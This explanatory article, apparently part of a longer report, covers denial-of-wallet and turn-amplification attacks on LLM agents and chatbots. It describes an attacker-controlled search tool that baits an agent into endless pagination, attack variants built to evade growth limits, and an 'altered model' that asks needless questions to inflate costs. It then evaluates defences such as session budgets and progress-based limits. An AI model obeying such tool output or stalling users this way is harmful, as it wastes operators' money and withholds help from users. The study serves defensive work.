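Suppose an agent looking for a report uses a search tool that an attacker controls. The tool returns a page of plausible partial matches, with a note that there are more on page two. The agent requests page two, which leads to page three, and so on. As in a long chat, the model rereads all the earlier results on each call. If each page is 1,000 tokens, this rereading adds 190,000 tokens of input over 20 calls, although the tool has sent only about 20,000.

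The researchers tried six versions of the attack. The simplest returns the same amount of text each time. Others change the format, spread the work over several tools, start small and grow later, ask the model for long output, or adjust the amount of text to stay below a suspected limit. Across 243 runs with six families of models, the most extreme session processed 14,293 times as much input as its first call.

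That multiple is a poor guide to cost, because it had a median of 36 and reached 209 even in harmless sessions with GPT-4o. Dollar figures are more useful. Of the 69 attack sessions with a listed price, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine harmless sessions cost 2.5 cents.

As with clarifying questions, most of the damage comes from the extra turns, so much depended on how long the agent kept going. Llama-3.3-70B ended all nine runs of the simplest attack within two turns. When Zhang and colleagues compared attacks with harmless tasks of the same length (four turns and four tool calls), the simplest attack cost only 25 to 31% more.

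### Shortening the history

Stopping the model from reprocessing all the earlier text can reduce the cost. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier tool results: keeping them in full, deleting them and leaving a note of where they came from, or replacing them with a short list of facts. A fixed program wrote the list, so this required no extra call to a model.

On tasks where the tool repeated the important facts each time, keeping everything cost 21 to 36% more than deleting or summarizing. On tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent completed 2 of 12 with deletion, for each of two providers. With summaries, it completed 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

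Deletion would be particularly bad for a chatbot that asks questions. If the software removed the user's earlier answers, even an uncompromised model would have to ask for them again, causing the repeated questions the operator was trying to prevent.

A list of facts is safer, but it wouldn't save much here. If the software replaced each question and answer in the worked example with 15 tokens, ten questions would still cost about 4.6 cents, down from 7.1, because the operator would still pay for its standing instructions and the new questions. Like the list, prompt caching doesn't get the user an answer, but it already lowers the cost to 3.4 cents in the simplest case, and rewriting the history can lose that discount.

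### Four limits and a stalled chat

Zhang and colleagues combined four controls that the agent's software checks before each call to the model. They set strict, moderate and relaxed versions of each. The growth control, for example, compares the input on the current turn, p_t, with the previous one. In its moderate version, it stops the session if

p_t − p_(t−1) > 10,000, or p_t − p_(t−1) > 2,000 and (p_t − p_(t−1))/p_1 > 3

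where p_1 is the input on the first turn. The second condition catches sudden growth in a small conversation without reacting to every new paragraph.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three versions, and the controls stopped every one. The growth control usually triggered first. Without it, five of the six types of attack lasted until the fourth to sixth turn instead of the second or third, and cost 4 to 15 times as much. Its moderate version wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 harmless sessions.

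Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so the researchers also constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to avoid the growth control. With all the controls on, the most expensive sequence cost 10.5 cents. The controls stopped 23 of 25 live attacks, and the provider's own limit on input size stopped the other two.

Zhang and colleagues did not test the controls on a chatbot that asks too many questions. The last column of the table is therefore a separate calculation, which applies their moderate limits to the ten questions in the worked example.

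| Control | Moderate limit | Ten clarifying questions |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of input | 50,000 tokens per session or 20,000 per turn | 12,150 in total and 1,890 on the last turn |
| Growth | More than 10,000 new tokens in a turn, or more than 2,000 if that is also over three times the first input | 150 new tokens per turn, 0.28 times the first input |
| Tool use | 5 turns in a row with tool calls, 3 calls per turn or 15 in total | No tool calls |
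| Cost | 10 cents | 7.1 cents |

None of the limits would stop the conversation. The growth control, which was the most effective against malicious tools, would be far from triggering because the questions and answers are so short. The cost limit would take effect after the thirteenth question, or after the eighth in its strict 5-cent version. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the conversation wouldn't cost 10 cents until the 109th question.

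The researchers designed these controls for agents, and they advise operators to set their own limits instead of copying the ones in the experiments. An operator of a chatbot on Opus 5.5 could set a limit of 2.5 cents, which the worked example would exceed with the fifth question. But a single useful answer of 1,200 tokens would exceed it too, so operators can't use a tight spending limit to distinguish five pointless questions from one long answer.

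Zhang and colleagues recommend that providers, operators, developers and users each be able to set a limit, and that the tightest apply. A user could lower the limit for a task but not raise it above the operator's. To defend against turn amplification, the operator needs at least one limit that the integrator can't control, such as a budget on the operator's account with the model provider, because a dishonest integrator would not enforce its own limit.

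### Spending more only after progress

Fixed limits also interrupt legitimate tasks. In the denial-of-wallet study, the moderate limit on tool use stopped all 60 legitimate tasks in one set at the sixth turn, since each needed 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule to allow a long series of tool calls as long as the input wasn't growing suspiciously. The revised rule stopped none of the tasks, although the cost limit still stopped seven.

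They then replaced the fixed cost limit with a progress-based budget. Each task had ten milestones that the agent's software could check. The agent could spend up to 10 cents at first, 13 cents after reaching seven milestones, and 16 cents after reaching all ten. Claims of progress from the model or a tool didn't count.

The researchers ran 24 tasks with Mistral Small 4, once with each kind of budget and with the other three controls switched off:

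| Result | Fixed limit of 10 cents | Progress-based budget |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Tasks stopped by the budget before completion | 9 | 0 |
| Tasks that failed because of a tool | 2 | 2 |
| Average cost per task | 9.9 cents | 11.3 cents |

The difference is large, but the progress-based budget also let the agent spend more. Zhang and colleagues did not test a fixed limit of 16 cents, under which the agent might have completed just as many of these tasks. The reason to check progress is that a higher fixed limit would also let an attacker make the agent spend more, but this comparison included no attacks, so it did not test this benefit.

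The order of the runs also had a strong effect. The fixed limit completed 4 of 12 tasks when it came first and 9 of 12 when it came second, while the progress-based budget completed 11 of 12 in both positions. Prompt caching is probably the reason, because the second run could reuse text that the first had stored and so stayed below 10 cents more often. The fixed limit had gone first in eight of the nine tasks that only the progress-based budget completed.

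In a smaller test, another model completed 9 of 12 tasks under the progress-based budget, which did not interrupt any task. When the same actions were replayed with a fixed limit of 10 cents, 7 tasks were completed. This suggests that the progress-based budget still has an advantage, but a smaller one.

### Checking progress in an ordinary chat

The tasks in that experiment came with ten milestones and an exact correct answer. Most chats have neither, but some customer-service requests have something similar. Suppose a refund requires an order number, the item and the reason for returning it. The operator could limit the chatbot to two questions and reset the count whenever the customer supplies one of the three missing facts.

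A customer who needs two attempts at every fact could then answer six questions, but a chatbot that asks about anything else would have to stop after two. In the worked example, those two questions would cost about 0.9 cents, while a fixed cap of six would let the chatbot ask all six for 3.5 cents. The software can check the order number and the item against the shop's records, but it can do little more than confirm that the customer gave a reason.

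The operator has to write the list of facts in advance, because an altered model that could add to it would always find another fact to request. A fixed list also limits hostile users, who can put off giving each fact only once before the allowance runs out.

Open-ended requests are harder. Deng and colleagues have a precise measure of progress, which they used to train their clarifier:

R = (1/L) [log p(G | x, Q, A) − log p(G | x)]

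G is a description of what the user really wants, L is its length in tokens, x is the conversation so far, Q is the question and A is the user's answer. The measure, R, is positive if the exchange raises the probability the model gives to the right description, and negative if it lowers it. Asking nothing scores zero, so a useless question can score lower than no question.

A live chatbot can't use this measure because nobody has written down what the user wants. A judge model could estimate whether each question helps, but its estimates may be unreliable. When Deng and colleagues instead trained a clarifier on a judge's ratings of question quality, the agent did as well on the shop's tasks as it did with their own method. On the airline's tasks, however, its success rate fell to 8%, compared with 14.3% without any questions. Turn amplification presents the same problem, because a question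 can sound sensible without helping the agent complete its task.

For many open-ended requests, the operator could require the chatbot to produce a usable draft before asking more questions. The chatbot would plan the holiday on reasonable assumptions, state them, and then ask what the user wants to change. In the conversation about environmental issues, it would have had to give three examples straight away. An altered model would probably fail to produce the draft, and the software could then hand the request to the second model.

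A wrong draft costs more than a question, and requiring a draft would be a bad rule for medical advice. But the rule gives the software something definite to check, and even a user who leaves early gets something from the conversation.

### What security guidance recommends

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes a list of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. One is "unbounded consumption", which includes denial of wallet. OWASP (2026) released the current edition in August. The security company Invicti reports that unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in this edition, with more attention to attacks that cost the victim far more than the attacker and to the resources that reasoning models use.

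The entry in the previous edition, OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, recommends 15 measures. Most have little to do with long conversations, such as filtering out tokens that make models malfunction, or hiding the probabilities behind a model's output. Four could limit many short turns if the operator applies them to whole conversations:

- **A limit on total actions.** If the software counts each clarifying question as an action, this becomes a turn cap.
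- **Management of resources.** OWASP advises operators to prevent any single user or request from using too much. Each request in a stalled conversation is small, so the operator would have to add them up.
- **Monitoring for unusual patterns.** This works if the operator records how many turns each request takes, as well as how many tokens.
- **Rate limits and quotas for each user.** A daily quota would stop a persistent hostile user, but it wouldn't solve the problem of an altered model.

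Limits on input size and processing time, which OWASP also recommends, wouldn't help because the messages are short and the replies are quick. OWASP recommends three other measures that make it harder to install an altered model: strict control over who can access model files, a central inventory of the models in use, and an approval process for each deployment. An operator could include a test with clear requests in that approval process.

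Advice published since the new edition comes closer to what is needed against turn amplification. Eilon Cohen, quoted by the security company ReversingLabs, argues that limiting the rate of chat requests is no longer enough, and that organisations also need budgets for each user and session. He is concerned about agents that turn one request into hundreds of operations, but a session budget would also limit a long chat.

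Operators may have to build a per-session budget themselves. Microsoft compared five tools for tracking or controlling what applications spend on language models. Four can stop an application that exceeds its budget, but they set budgets for units such as users, teams, projects or runs of an agent. Only Langfuse tracks spending by session, and it can't stop an application that exceeds its budget.
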